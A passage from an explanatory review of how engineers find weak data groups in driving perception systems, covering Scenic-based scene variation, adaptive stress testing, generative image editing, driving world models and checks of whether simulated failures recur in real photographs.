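| Position, heading and colour, slightly | 62.8% |
| Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, at the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, staying close at the same viewing angle | 52.4% |
| Position and car model, staying close | 58.6% |

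Recall was 98.6% or higher throughout, so the detector almost always found the car and the errors were extra boxes. Changing only the car's model and colour nearly restored the detector's usual precision of 83.1%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, viewing angle and closeness to the camera contributed to the errors, and the background mattered least.

The evidence that closeness matters includes the drop from 58.9% to 52.4% when the car had to stay near the camera. That drop could be due to chance, because each figure rests on fewer than 300 boxes and the difference has a margin of error of about eight points. The background seems to matter more than they concluded. With a new model and colour, precision was 80.3% on the original street but 61.3% when the street varied too, a gap too large for chance. Most other cars were apparently easy to detect on the original street.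 The only program that varied colour but kept the same model changed it only slightly, along with position and heading, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement to 80.3% came from colour.

Retraining gave better evidence about closeness. Fremont and colleagues replaced 400 of the training images with new images of cars close to the camera. Precision on a general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image, precision fell to 78.7%. New images that fit a general description of the failure were much more useful than altered copies of the failed image. A comparison with 400 new images of distant cars would show how much of the gain came from closeness rather than from using new images.

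### Extracting the rules automatically

Fremont and colleagues had to guess which features to vary next. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated that step in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, using the same detector design and game. They started with a hand-written Scenic program, generated 950 images from it, and marked the detector's output on each as correct or incorrect. They then used standard rule-learning algorithms to search for feature ranges in which errors were common, added the resulting rules to the program, and generated 500 new images to check them.

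In one scenario, a car cuts across a striped traffic island. The detector failed on 34.7% of the original images, and on 87.2% when the car was a Pranger model within 8.84 metres of the camera and in a certain part of the road. This agrees with Fremont and colleagues' finding about close cars.

Another rule raised the error rate from 10.4% to 57.3%, but it specified the models of three cars and narrow ranges for the red, green and blue values of their paint. An engineer could generate more scenes that fit this rule but would struggle to say what they have in common, or to ask a team to collect real examples. So a rule can predict failures well without describing a useful data group.

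Another problem was that the game sometimes put pedestrians near the camera even though the program had not specified any, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues could neither remove these pedestrians nor record them as a feature, so the rules could not include them.

### Comparing two designs on the same changes

In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) compared classifiers using scene variations they specified themselves. They rendered 272,000 images of 92 object models in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. They changed one thing at a time in regular steps, rotating the object, shrinking it, moving the camera around it, raising the camera from level to overhead, or sliding another object in front.

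Ruiz and colleagues compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels through small filters, while transformers calculate how strongly each patch of the image should influence others. They formed five pairs of networks, with the two in each pair nearly equal in size and similarly accurate on real photographs.

One network may be more accurate than the other on artificial images in general, which would distort a plain comparison of accuracy. Ruiz and colleagues therefore started with an easy view, kept only the images that a network classified correctly, and measured the share it still classified correctly after the change. They counted a classification as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

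ConvNeXt generally kept more of its correct answers than Swin when the viewpoint changed. It also did better on small objects in three of the five pairs and about the same in the other two. Swin kept more of its correct answers when another object hid most of the target. In both designs, larger networks and those trained on more data were more robust.

This measure removes one bias but can introduce another, because each network is scored on a different set of images. Suppose one network recognises 100 objects at first and still recognises 70 after the change, while a weaker one recognises only the 50 easiest and then 40 of those. The weaker network scores 80% against 70%, although it recognises far fewer objects after the change. In the largest pair, ConvNeXt recognised more of the full-size objects (93.8% against 90.5%) and still recognised a larger share of them as they shrank, so this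 bias can't explain its lead. It might explain part of Swin's lead on hidden objects. Comparing the networks only on images that both got right at first would remove the bias.

*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of 20 classifiers, using objects from 100 ImageNet classes and varying nine properties of the camera, lighting and background together. ConvNeXt's weaknesses were more like those of the transformers than those of older convolutional networks. The differences that Ruiz and colleagues found are therefore better read as differences between two particular designs than between convolutional networks and transformers in general.

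Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences on every classifier. That ranking depends partly on the ranges that Galella and colleagues specified. They let distance vary from 1 to 8 units and measured each property's effect relative to its own range. If they had let distance vary only from 1 to 2, it would probably have shown a smaller effect on the same classifiers.

### Searching for single failures

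Other tools search for individual failures instead of comparing conditions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because a search can almost always find some failure, such as a crash that no driving system could avoid because an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment. A learning algorithm chooses small disturbances at each time step and earns a higher reward for reaching a failure through likely ones. Lee and colleagues applied the method to a system that prevents collisions between aircraft.

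Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method on a commercial planner for driverless lorries. In their main scenario, a vehicle merges in front of the lorry. They added an error at each moment to the lorry's estimate of the other vehicle's position, but did not change the weather or the type of vehicle. The typical error along the road was one metre plus 2% of the distance, or two metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The experiment therefore tested how the planner copes with perception errors, not whether a detector would make them.

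They compared three ways of choosing the errors. Drawing them at random from the noise model produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The third method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model on sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains on those. It caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs.

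The 94.6% measures how well the algorithm learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash. The algorithm's error sequences were far less likely under the noise model than those from diffusion-based sampling. Diffusion-based sampling produced nine collisions. Warner and colleagues judged four of them unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could, and attributed the other five to the planner.

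Warner and colleagues then sorted 300 of the failures from adaptive stress testing into types. Each failure is a long list of position errors, one for each time step and direction. They used principal component analysis to approximate each list as a weighted sum of a few basic patterns, then clustered the results into three failure modes and turned each mode back into a typical sequence of errors. Replaying these sequences caused failures in every scenario they tried.

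The three modes probably don't cover all the ways the truck can fail. The first three patterns account for only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. Adaptive stress testing also tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, and clustering its output can't reveal the kinds it missed.

A mode here is a sequence of errors, such as the other vehicle seeming to drift left just before the crash. A team can't collect photographs of this the way it could of bicycles or wet roads, but it could combine the two kinds of search. If scene edits showed that darkness shifts a detector's position estimates to the left, the team would know that this error is both common and dangerous.

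### Written ranges or learned proposals?

The number of possible scenes grows quickly as engineers specify more attributes to vary. If each attribute has ten values, five attributes give 100,000 scenes and six give a million. Leclerc and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to render a detailed image, but produced around 100 images a second by spreading the work over many processors.

| Attributes, with ten values each | Scenes | One at a time, 15 seconds each | At 100 images a second |
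|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 17 days | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 1 million | 174 days | 2.8 hours |
| 9 | 1 billion | 475 years | 116 days |

These times are for a single object in a single environment. Sampling avoids most of this time if the aim is to find groups defined by one or two properties. In 10,000 random scenes with five attributes of ten values each, each value appears about 1,000 times and each pair of values about 100 times, but a particular combination of all five has about a 10% chance of appearing. For the same reason, Causal Scene BERT could rank vehicle types with 10,000 edits, although its scenes contained hundreds of tokens.

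Galella and colleagues sampled their nine properties more evenly, using Latin hypercube sampling. For 5,000 images of an object, this method divides the range of each property into 5,000 slices and uses every slice once. They then fitted formulas that included the effect of each property and each pair of properties. This approach works well for effects that change gradually, but it could miss a failure as narrow as the orange in the mountains.

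Learned proposals tend to produce more realistic scenes than plain ranges do. Resnick and colleagues found that drawing uniformly even from sensible categories produced unlikely scenes. Scenic narrows this gap by letting an engineer write rules about what belongs on a road. When Resnick and colleagues compared the masked language model with random edits, the model made a clearer difference to headings than to vehicle types. Much of that benefit might also come from a Scenic rule that keeps cars within 10 degrees of the road's direction, which Fremont and colleagues used for their training images. But someone has to think of each rule, whereas a learned model can pick up regularities that nobody wrote down.

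Engineers can cover rare conditions better by writing the ranges themselves. They can ask for an overturned lorry or a sun angle between two weather presets, neither of which Causal Scene BERT is likely to propose. But the resulting failure rates reflect the distribution the engineers wrote, not real traffic. If half the test scenes are rainy nights, the average failure rate will be too high for a city with little rain, and the engineers must reweight the results by how common each condition is.

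Learned proposals also need manual work, because someone has to build the scene generator that the model learns from. The two approaches could share software. Resnick and colleagues note that their method could in theory run inside 3DB, with the masked language model replacing the grid policy.

Writing scenarios is getting easier. *Scenic* (2020) describes a later version of the language that also covers how vehicles and people behave over time. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses this version to build a driving benchmark, with ranges for properties such as speed and braking force so that one program covers many scenes. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn written crash descriptions into Scenic programs. The researchers ran these programs in CARLA with varied starting positions, speeds and surroundings, and reproduced collisions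 such as a side impact after a brake failure. Crash reports are a convenient source of scenarios, but they cover only conditions in which a crash has already happened.

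## Can generative models make or edit the test scenes?

Generative models can make test scenes that no simulator's catalogue contains, and they can edit photographs of real streets. But they make mistakes that a simulator does not. For example, an editing model may delete a parked car while adding a stop sign, so a low score on that image is poor evidence of a flaw in the detector.

In CARLA, someone has to build a 3D model of an object before anyone can test a detector on it. Resnick and colleagues ranked the three bicycles that CARLA had, so their search could not have flagged a cargo bike, or the tree-carrying trucks that Cheng and colleagues' detector almost always missed. Because an image generator is trained on a vast number of photographs, it can draw most things that an engineer can describe.

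### Searching through descriptions

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, searched for weak groups by writing descriptions and generating images of them with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They tested classifiers, so they needed no bounding boxes. For minivans, they varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. Testing them all at 16 images each would have taken about 300,000 images. They instead used combinatorial testing, which picks a smaller set of descriptions in which every combination of values for any three properties appears at least once. This required 1,230 descriptions and about 20,000 images.

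One of the descriptions that caused the most errors was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowploughs. Changing only one property of an ordinary minivan scene did not mislead it, so a search using single edits would have missed this group. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the classifier made this mistake because snowploughs are often orange and in snow, and a rear view hides the fact that the minivan has no plough.

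Rare combinations of colour, type and background hardly ever appear unless the prompt names them. When the researchers requested "an image of a car" 40,000 times, some combinations turned up in fewer than one image in 10,000. When they named the combination, about 89% of the images matched it, according to an automatic check.

The other 11% can cause false alarms. A generator that has learned to associate orange vehicles in snow with snowploughs may draw a snowplough instead of a minivan, and the classifier would then be right. Metzen and colleagues answer this objection by comparing classifiers. VGG16 labelled 25% of the images as snowploughs, but ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% that way, so nearly all the images probably did show minivans. But on 16 real photographs that fitted the description, ConvNeXt-B made the mistake six times and VGG16 eight times. Either ConvNeXt-B is much weaker than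 the generated images suggested, or the search for matching photographs favoured difficult ones.

### Turning a car and painting a street around it

A text prompt is a poor way to specify geometry. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for a blue sports car, turned by 50 degrees, in the centre of a grey background. The car's angle varied between images, the frame cut off part of the car, and the model sometimes mixed up the colours of the car and the background.

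SCROD gives each of these properties to a separate step.

1. A segmentation model cuts a car out of a photograph.
2. A generator redraws the car in another colour, following the edges of the original.
3. Another model draws the car from a new angle, without needing a 3D model of it.
4. The program shrinks the car and places it in the image.
5. A generator paints a street around it, or the program leaves a plain background.

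The steps take about 50 seconds per image on one data-centre processor. Because the program places the car, the position of the true box is also known.

The detector FCOS mistook a small purple SUV for a bus in all 16 images, each with a different background. When the SUV was larger, FCOS recognised it as a car in 13 of 16 images. FCOS also mistook a purple coupé for a suitcase in all 16 images at −80 degrees, but in none at −70 degrees.

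The coupé result may come from a drawing error. The researchers used 16 different backgrounds but kept the car's random seed fixed, so a misshapen coupé at −80 degrees would have appeared in every image. Redrawing the car with several seeds at each angle would test this. The SUV comparison is less likely to be affected, because changing a car's size does not require redrawing it from another angle.

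### From an overhead plan to a camera view

SCROD handles only one car, so it can't test what happens when one vehicle hides another. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) extends SCROD to several cars with a method called BEV2EGO, short for "bird's-eye view to ego view", where "ego" means the car that carries the camera.

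The program starts with a plan of the road and cars seen from above, then calculates where each car belongs in the camera's image. For a simple camera with focal length *f*, a point that is *X* to the side, *Y* up or down and *Z* ahead appears at

*x* = *f* × *X* ÷ *Z* and *y* = *f* × *Y* ÷ *Z*

so a car twice as far away looks half as large.

The program must also calculate which side of each car faces the camera, because it uses pictures of cars rather than 3D models. When a car turned by 45 degrees is straight ahead, the camera sees it at 45 degrees. If the car moves to the right without turning, until it is 45 degrees off the camera's axis, the camera sees it at 90 degrees. Pasting in the 45-degree picture there would make the car look as if it had turned.

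A generator then paints everything around the cars. SCROD's generator had no information about the road, and sometimes put cars on trees or on the sea. For BEV2EGO, the researchers trained a model on about 5,400 street photographs with marked roads, so that it could paint the road where the plan required it. They compared four ways of painting on 120 scenes. An ordinary inpainting model preserved the cars' pixels but often extended a car into a larger vehicle. The road-guided model kept the road in place but changed the cars' colours. Combining the two worked best.

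They judged the results with four automatic measures. One compared a segmentation model's outline of each car after painting with the original outline. Another used a question-answering model to check the picture for a road and for cars of the right colour and type. The remaining two measured how much the painting had changed the picture inside each car's original outline.

The outline check matters because a car's labeled box no longer fits if the generative model enlarges the car. Suppose the program places a car 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the model extends it to 150 by 70. A detector that draws a perfect box around the car in the picture then gets an IoU of 5,000 ÷ 10,500 = 0.48, which counts as a miss under the usual threshold of 0.5.

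### A lasting failure or a bad picture?

Boreiko and colleagues generated 1,200 scenes with two cars close together, and painted each scene nine times with different random seeds. They scored a detector on each scene as

failure score = 1 − median of the nine highest "car" confidences

where only boxes with enough overlap with the true region count. An image with no such box contributes a confidence of zero.

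Suppose a detector's nine confidences are 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.10 and 0. The median is 0.88, so the failure score is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. With the mean, the score would be 0.29, mostly because of two images in which the generative model may have drawn the car badly. With the median, the failure score is high only if the detector does badly on at least five of the nine images.

Taking the median works well when bad pictures are rare. If the generator spoils one picture in five at random, at least five of the nine will be bad in about 2% of scenes, or 24 of the 1,200. If it spoils two in five, that happens in 27% of scenes. Bad pictures may also cluster in scenes that are hard to paint. The median can also hide real failures. A detector that misses a car completely in four pictures and finds it with a confidence of 0.9 in the other five gets a score of 0.10, even if something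 real, such as a dark background, caused the four misses.

These are the results for five detectors, with failure scores multiplied by 100. Standard precision is AP on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, averaged over classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | Standard precision (higher is better) | Failure score (lower is better) | Failure score, sports cars |
|---|---|---|---|
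| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 57.0 |

YOLOv5x6 had the best standard precision but failed more than Faster R-CNN on the generated scenes. (This Faster R-CNN is stronger than the small version Resnick's team trained.) Boreiko and colleagues conclude that engineers should test detectors on weak groups as well as on average, which is sensible whatever explains the reversal.

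The failure score depends on the detector's confidence, so YOLOv5x6's score of 31.5 does not mean that it missed 31.5% of the cars. A detector that found every car with a confidence of 0.70 would score 30, and one that found the same cars with a confidence of 0.90 would score 10, though both could have the same AP. Part of the reversal could therefore come from how YOLOv5x6 and the other detector assign confidence. The failure score also ignores false boxes, which AP counts.

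The earlier SCROD tests are another reason for caution. With a single car on a plain background, YOLOv5x6 had an average error rate of 7%, against 27% for the same kind of Faster R-CNN. YOLOv5x6 may do worse when cars hide one another, or the new score may penalize it more. To find out, an engineer could set each detector's cut-off so that both produce the same number of false boxes on ordinary photographs, then count the cars each one misses in the two-car scenes.

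Comparing groups for a single detector avoids much of this problem. Four of the five detectors did worst on sports cars, and the fifth, YOLOv8n, did only slightly worse on Smart cars than on sports cars. The effect of occlusion followed a similar pattern in composites of real photographs.

Some of the failures are too narrow to be useful groups. Faster R-CNN mistook a black sports car behind a green SUV for a boat, in a scene generated from a prompt that included a nearby lake. Changing the car's colour corrected the mistake. A team could hardly collect photographs of "black sports cars behind green SUVs near lakes", and wouldn't know whether the lake mattered until it had edited the scene to show the same cars on an ordinary street.

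### Rebuilding a recorded drive

BEV2EGO's streets are invented, but engineers can also rebuild a recorded drive in three dimensions. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes the two main techniques. A neural radiance field represents the scene as a continuous function of position, while 3D Gaussian splatting represents it as a large collection of soft, coloured blobs. A program fits either one to the recorded images and can then render views that the camera never took. Systems such as UniSim and Street Gaussians separate moving vehicles from the background, so an engineer can move or remove a vehicle without changing the rest of the street.

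Fitting each scene used to take too long for the millions of clips a fleet records. *Instant NuRec* (2026) presents a network that turns a short multi-camera recording into an editable scene in one pass, so a new clip is ready to simulate in seconds instead of hours.

These reconstructions are least reliable where the cameras saw little. *RECAST* (2026) points out that the recording only weakly constrains the unseen sides of a vehicle. This would affect a test of oncoming cars, because if the recording shows a car only from behind and an engineer turns it around, the program has no pictures of its front. Some systems replace the car with another photographed from every side, but this changes the car as well as its heading. *RECAST* instead generates a complete vehicle from a view of the original, so the front is partly a guess. An engineer could avoid both problems by inserting the same fully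 photographed car at each heading and comparing those two images.

Changing the weather is harder. Panev and colleagues note that reconstructions of this kind mix shape, lighting and texture in one representation, so they are poorly suited to changing only one. If an engineer removes the sun from a rebuilt street, the shadows it cast during the recording may remain.

### World models and rare events

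A driving world model generates video from earlier frames and instructions. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It produces camera images and matching lidar data. Engineers can control the test car's movements, the layout of the road and traffic, and, through text, the weather and time of day. Waymo's example scenes include an elephant, a tornado and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. According to Waymo, the model's output stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one, where reconstructions do not.

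Waymo gave no figures for how often the video matches the request or how well its perception software performed on these scenes. One example, published in February 2026, shows a flooded cul-de-sac. In April, a Waymo car detected deep water on a flooded road and kept driving, so a company's ability to simulate a hazard does not guarantee that its cars will respond safely.

A text prompt is also not enough for scoring a detector, because it doesn't specify where the true boxes are. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a world model that generates synchronised video for seven cameras from 3D boxes, a detailed map and the camera car's path. The same boxes could serve as labels if the generator puts each vehicle where its box is and adds no other vehicles.

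### When is a generated video an answer to "what if"?

Suppose a recording shows a car pulling out of a side street, and an engineer asks what the camera would have recorded if the test car had accelerated a moment earlier. The other car should still pull out. But a world model usually receives only the frames before the change and the test car's new path. If the other car isn't visible in those frames, the model can generate a realistic drive in which that car never appears.

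Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, call this output a direct prediction and distinguish it from a counterfactual, which concerns one particular drive. If *H* is the history before the change, *F*⁺ the rest of the recording, *a*′ the new action and *Y* the video, then

- a counterfactual comes from *p*(*Y*ₐ′ | *H*, *F*⁺)
- a direct prediction comes from *p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*′)

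The counterfactual uses what the rest of the recording showed, including the car in the side street, while the direct prediction draws from all the drives that could have begun the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested direct predictions in CARLA, where they ran each of 186 cases three times: as originally driven, with the test car's speed changed, and with its speed changed and the event removed. They compared each generated video with the two changed-speed runs. A score of 0 means the video fully matches the run without the event, and 1 means it fully matches the run with the event. Direct predictions from two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, so they were closer to the runs without the event.

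The researchers then supplied the missing evidence by estimating the distance of each pixel in the rest of the recording and moving the pixels to where they would appear from the new camera position. The world models filled the gaps. This raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.70. Almost all of the gain came from moving the pixels, which alone gave 0.65 to 0.68. The world models mainly made the pictures look better.

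Even a high score doesn't prove that the video shows the right drive. When Zhang and colleagues substituted pixels from a different case with a similar event, the scores were still 0.58 to 0.64, although a separate measure of visual difference showed the mismatch. Their test also covers only one second after the change, with other vehicles following a fixed script. Over a longer period, real drivers and pedestrians would react to the change. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped for a slower car would keep walking in a video built from the recording.

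A plausible video is still useful for testing a detector, because the detector should find the cars in it whether or not they match a particular drive. But it is a poor "after" image for measuring a score change. If an engineer asks for rain and the model also removes three parked cars, δ includes the effect of both changes.

Averaging over many videos only partly solves this. Across hundreds of dry and rainy versions generated from the same starting frames, random differences in traffic would mostly cancel out. But if the model has learned that rainy streets are emptier, the rainy versions will contain fewer cars on average, and the comparison will still mix the effects of traffic and weather. Both sets should come from the generator, since comparing rainy generated videos with dry recordings would also measure how the detector responds to generated video in general.

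### Editing errors that look like detector failures

An image editor has an advantage here because it receives the whole original picture and has to change only part of it. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *SparseWAM* (2026) that an edit "can fail silently", for example by leaving a removed vehicle partly visible or by changing other traffic or the road. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), an editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the street and deleted parked cars.

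If a generative model deletes or adds cars by mistake while editing an image, the original labels become wrong. Suppose the image has four labelled cars and the model removes two. A detector that finds both remaining cars will score 50% recall instead of 100%, even though it missed nothing. If the model adds a car that nobody requested, a correct box on that car counts as a false positive.

Reported error rates differ greatly. Yang and colleagues had an editing model remove the vehicle ahead, add a pedestrian, or change the scene to night or rain. Two people inspected every result and rejected 1.82% of the first attempts. *TrafficImag* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading editing models on images from fixed roadside cameras. The best succeeded in 90.0% of removals and 76.7% of insertions.

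The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Yang's team asked for a pedestrian somewhere on the road ahead, while Li and colleagues required an inserted vehicle to have the right lane, size and heading. A test of how heading or distance affects a detector needs that precision, so the higher error rate is more relevant to it.

An error rate of that size can make a group appear to underperform when it doesn't. Suppose that adding a certain bicycle truly harms detection in 5% of scenes, that the editor spoils 23% of the images, and that half of the spoiled images lower the score enough to count as harm. The measured rate of harm will be 0.77 × 5% + 0.23 × 50%, or about 15%, close to the rate for one of the bicycles that Causal Scene BERT ranked as hard. If the editor spoils only 1.8% of the images, the measured rate will be about 6%.

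Video adds more chances for error. Li and colleagues accepted a generated video only if the starting image was right, the chosen vehicle behaved as requested, it interacted properly with nearby traffic, and everything else stayed the same. The best generator met all four conditions in 33 of 60 videos (55%) and changed things it should have left alone in 18%. With corrected starting images and instructions, 77% of the videos passed, so many of the failures came from steps before video generation.

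Keeping an explicit representation of the scene seems to help. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) compares its system, which edits driving scenes from written instructions, with editing one image and then animating it. The system scored 82% for following instructions about appearance and 72% for behaviour, against 52% and 39% for the alternative. It also disturbed the structure of the original scene less than half as much. Its instruction-following scores are still too low for anyone to use the edited scenes unchecked.

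### Checking the edits

*ExceptionDrive* (2026), a set of nuScenes scenes with added hazards, uses a vision-language model before editing to reject scenes where the hazard would not fit or would require large changes to the street. After editing, people inspect the images with low quality scores and a random sample of those that passed.

Panev and colleagues, who test detectors on aerial images, use a model to label each generated image with its scene type, season and weather. If they asked for snow but the image shows rain, they count it as rain. This lets them keep the image, but it relies on the model to recognise the weather correctly.

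They also had to create the boxes, since their image generator supplied none. Labels from an existing detector would have repeated its errors, so they combined boxes from several general-purpose models and had people accept or reject each one. They cite estimates that this decision takes about one second, while drawing a box by hand takes 26. But reviewers who only accept or reject boxes can't label a vehicle that every model missed, so the test may leave out the vehicles that are hardest to detect.

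Running a second detector is an easy additional check. If it finds the bicycle that the first one missed, the bicycle is probably recognisable. If both miss it, the picture may be bad or the bicycle may be hard for every detector. A person has to look at those cases, because discarding them all would hide any weakness that the detectors share.

People can focus their review on the harmful edits, those that lower the detector's score. If 10% of 10,000 edits are harmful, reviewing those 1,000 would remove most of the false alarms. The reviewers should also see a random sample of the harmless edits, without knowing which are which, because some of those edits may have failed. If an editor fails to add a bicycle, the score stays the same and the program records that the detector handled a bicycle well.

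## Do failures found in simulation also occur in real images?

Many failures found in simulation also occur in real images, but not all do. When researchers rebuilt simulated scenes with real objects, a classifier's successes and failures matched those in simulation in 85% of cases. However, a small self-driving car that failed every simulated run of one obstacle course completed every real run, then failed in a room where the simulation had predicted no trouble. None of the tests below ranked a detector's data groups in simulation and then again on real photographs, which is the comparison that matters most for finding data groups.

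### What has to match

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the simulation-to-reality gap to differences in object appearance, surrounding conditions, sensors, backgrounds and scene composition. Researchers measure the gap by checking whether simulated and real images look alike, whether a model gives the same output on both, or whether it relies on the same parts of both. These checks can give different results for the same pair of images.

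For group discovery, the groups that are hard in simulation must also be hard in reality, in roughly the same order, but the scores themselves can differ. Here is a hypothetical detector's recall on real images and in two simulators.

| | Real images | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 95% | 80% | 93% |
| Lorries | 90% | 74% | 60% |
| Motorcycles | 70% | 55% | 71% |
| Bicycles | 50% | 40% | 85% |
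| Average | 76% | 62% | 77% |

Simulator B predicts average performance on real images almost exactly, but engineers who relied on it to decide what data to collect would photograph lorries, which are the wrong group. Simulator A underestimates average performance by 14 points but ranks all four groups in the correct order.

The choice of detector also matters. Resnick and colleagues trained theirs on CARLA images, so its weak groups may partly reflect CARLA's traffic. Such a detector is a poor substitute for one in a real car. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, a detector trained on simulator copies of real drives reached an mAP of only 6.9 on real images, against 37.6 for one trained on the original recordings. To learn about their own car, engineers should run its own detector in the simulator. But that detector learned from real images, so it may fail simply because simulated scenes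 look a little different.

### Realistic pictures

Even judging whether a picture looks real is difficult. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) compares two automatic methods on images edited to show fog, rain, snow or night. One uses a vision-language model to accept or reject each picture. The other measures distances between pictures in the internal representations of two image models. The two methods gave sharply different results for night scenes. The vision-language model accepted 95.8% of the pictures from the two best generators, but the distances were large, perhaps because the representations respond mainly to overall brightness and colour.

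Some differences that matter to a detector have little to do with looks. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines simulated copies of two real intersections, in Hannover and Los Angeles, used to train detectors for roadside lidar. Four differences decided how well the detectors did on real data:

- The copies contained no walking pedestrians.
- A simulated frame had about 220,000 measured points, and a real test frame had 50,000.
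- Simulated objects were smaller, with fewer points on them and tighter boxes than human annotators draw.
- In the Hannover copy, the sensor's frame of reference was offset from the real one.

The tighter boxes can cause a gap without any fault in the rendering. A box that is 10% too small in length, width and height covers only 73% of the annotated volume, even if perfectly centred. The missing pedestrians are worse for group discovery, because no search could flag them.

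### Rebuilding simulated scenes in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues checked 3DB's results against photographs. They used 3D models of a studio room and of objects such as a mug, a sandal, a hammer and a drill. For each object, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated each scene in the real room, using a phone app to line up the object with the rendering, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both.

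This is good evidence that the simulated failures were not just rendering artefacts. Each object had five successes and five failures in simulation, so if these were unrelated to the results on photographs, the two would agree 50% of the time on average, regardless of the classifier's real-world accuracy.

The 85% averages over equal numbers of simulated failures and successes, so it is not the share of simulated failures that also occur in real images. Leclerc and colleagues also calculated the shares for failures and successes separately for each object. They call the share of simulated failures that recurred in the photographs the negative predictive value. It applies to this classifier in this room if the five chosen failures were typical, but it would not carry over to a detector that rarely fails.

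To see why, suppose a simulator flags 85% of the scenes on which a model really fails and wrongly flags 15% of those on which it succeeds. These are the results for 1,000 scenes.

| Real failure rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 75 | 85% |
| 10% | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 2% | 17 | 147 | 10% |

The simulator is equally good in every row. But when failures are rare, the detector handles so many scenes correctly that false alarms outnumber real failures. A team with a good detector could rebuild ten flagged scenes and find that nine cause no failures on the road.

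Groups can survive this better than single scenes. With the same error rates, the failure rate in simulation is

simulated rate = 15% + 0.70 × real rate

so a group with a real failure rate of 2% shows 16% in simulation, and one with 40% shows 43%. The rates are wrong but the order is right. The order breaks down when the simulator makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. If it wrongly flags 40% of the good scenes in one group, that group will show a failure rate of 41% in simulation even if its real rate is only 2%.

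This problem may have affected the room test, where agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. Leclerc and colleagues had already adjusted the reflectance and roughness of their scanned objects by hand, and they suggest that more precise textures might help. With only ten photographs per object, the differences are uncertain (eight matches out of ten would have a 95% interval of 49% to 94%). But cars are mostly painted metal and glass, so anyone ranking vehicles in a simulator should check whether reflections affect some types more than others.

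*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) also compares rendered and real images, in this case of a car's interior. The researchers recreated 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, using a doll as the baby, and asked an industrial vision-language system about twelve features, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt. The system was right on both the rendered and real images, or wrong on both, for 89% of the features.

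That looks better than 85% but may be weaker evidence. If a system was right about 90% of the features in each set, its results would match on 82% of them even if its errors in the two sets were unrelated. The test also counts a scene as a failure if any one feature is wrong. If the disagreements were spread evenly, only about a quarter of the scenes would match on all twelve features. More than that probably matched, because the disagreements clustered on luggage half hidden behind the front seats and on seat belts worn over black shirts. This clustering is also a concern, because a search is meant to rank describable groups like these.

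### Pedestrians in the dark

*Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to road detection that used darkened real photographs instead of newly rendered scenes. A camera's raw file records roughly how many electrons the light released at each pixel. To simulate dimmer light, the researchers removed electrons from these counts at random, which gave the darkened images realistic sensor noise.

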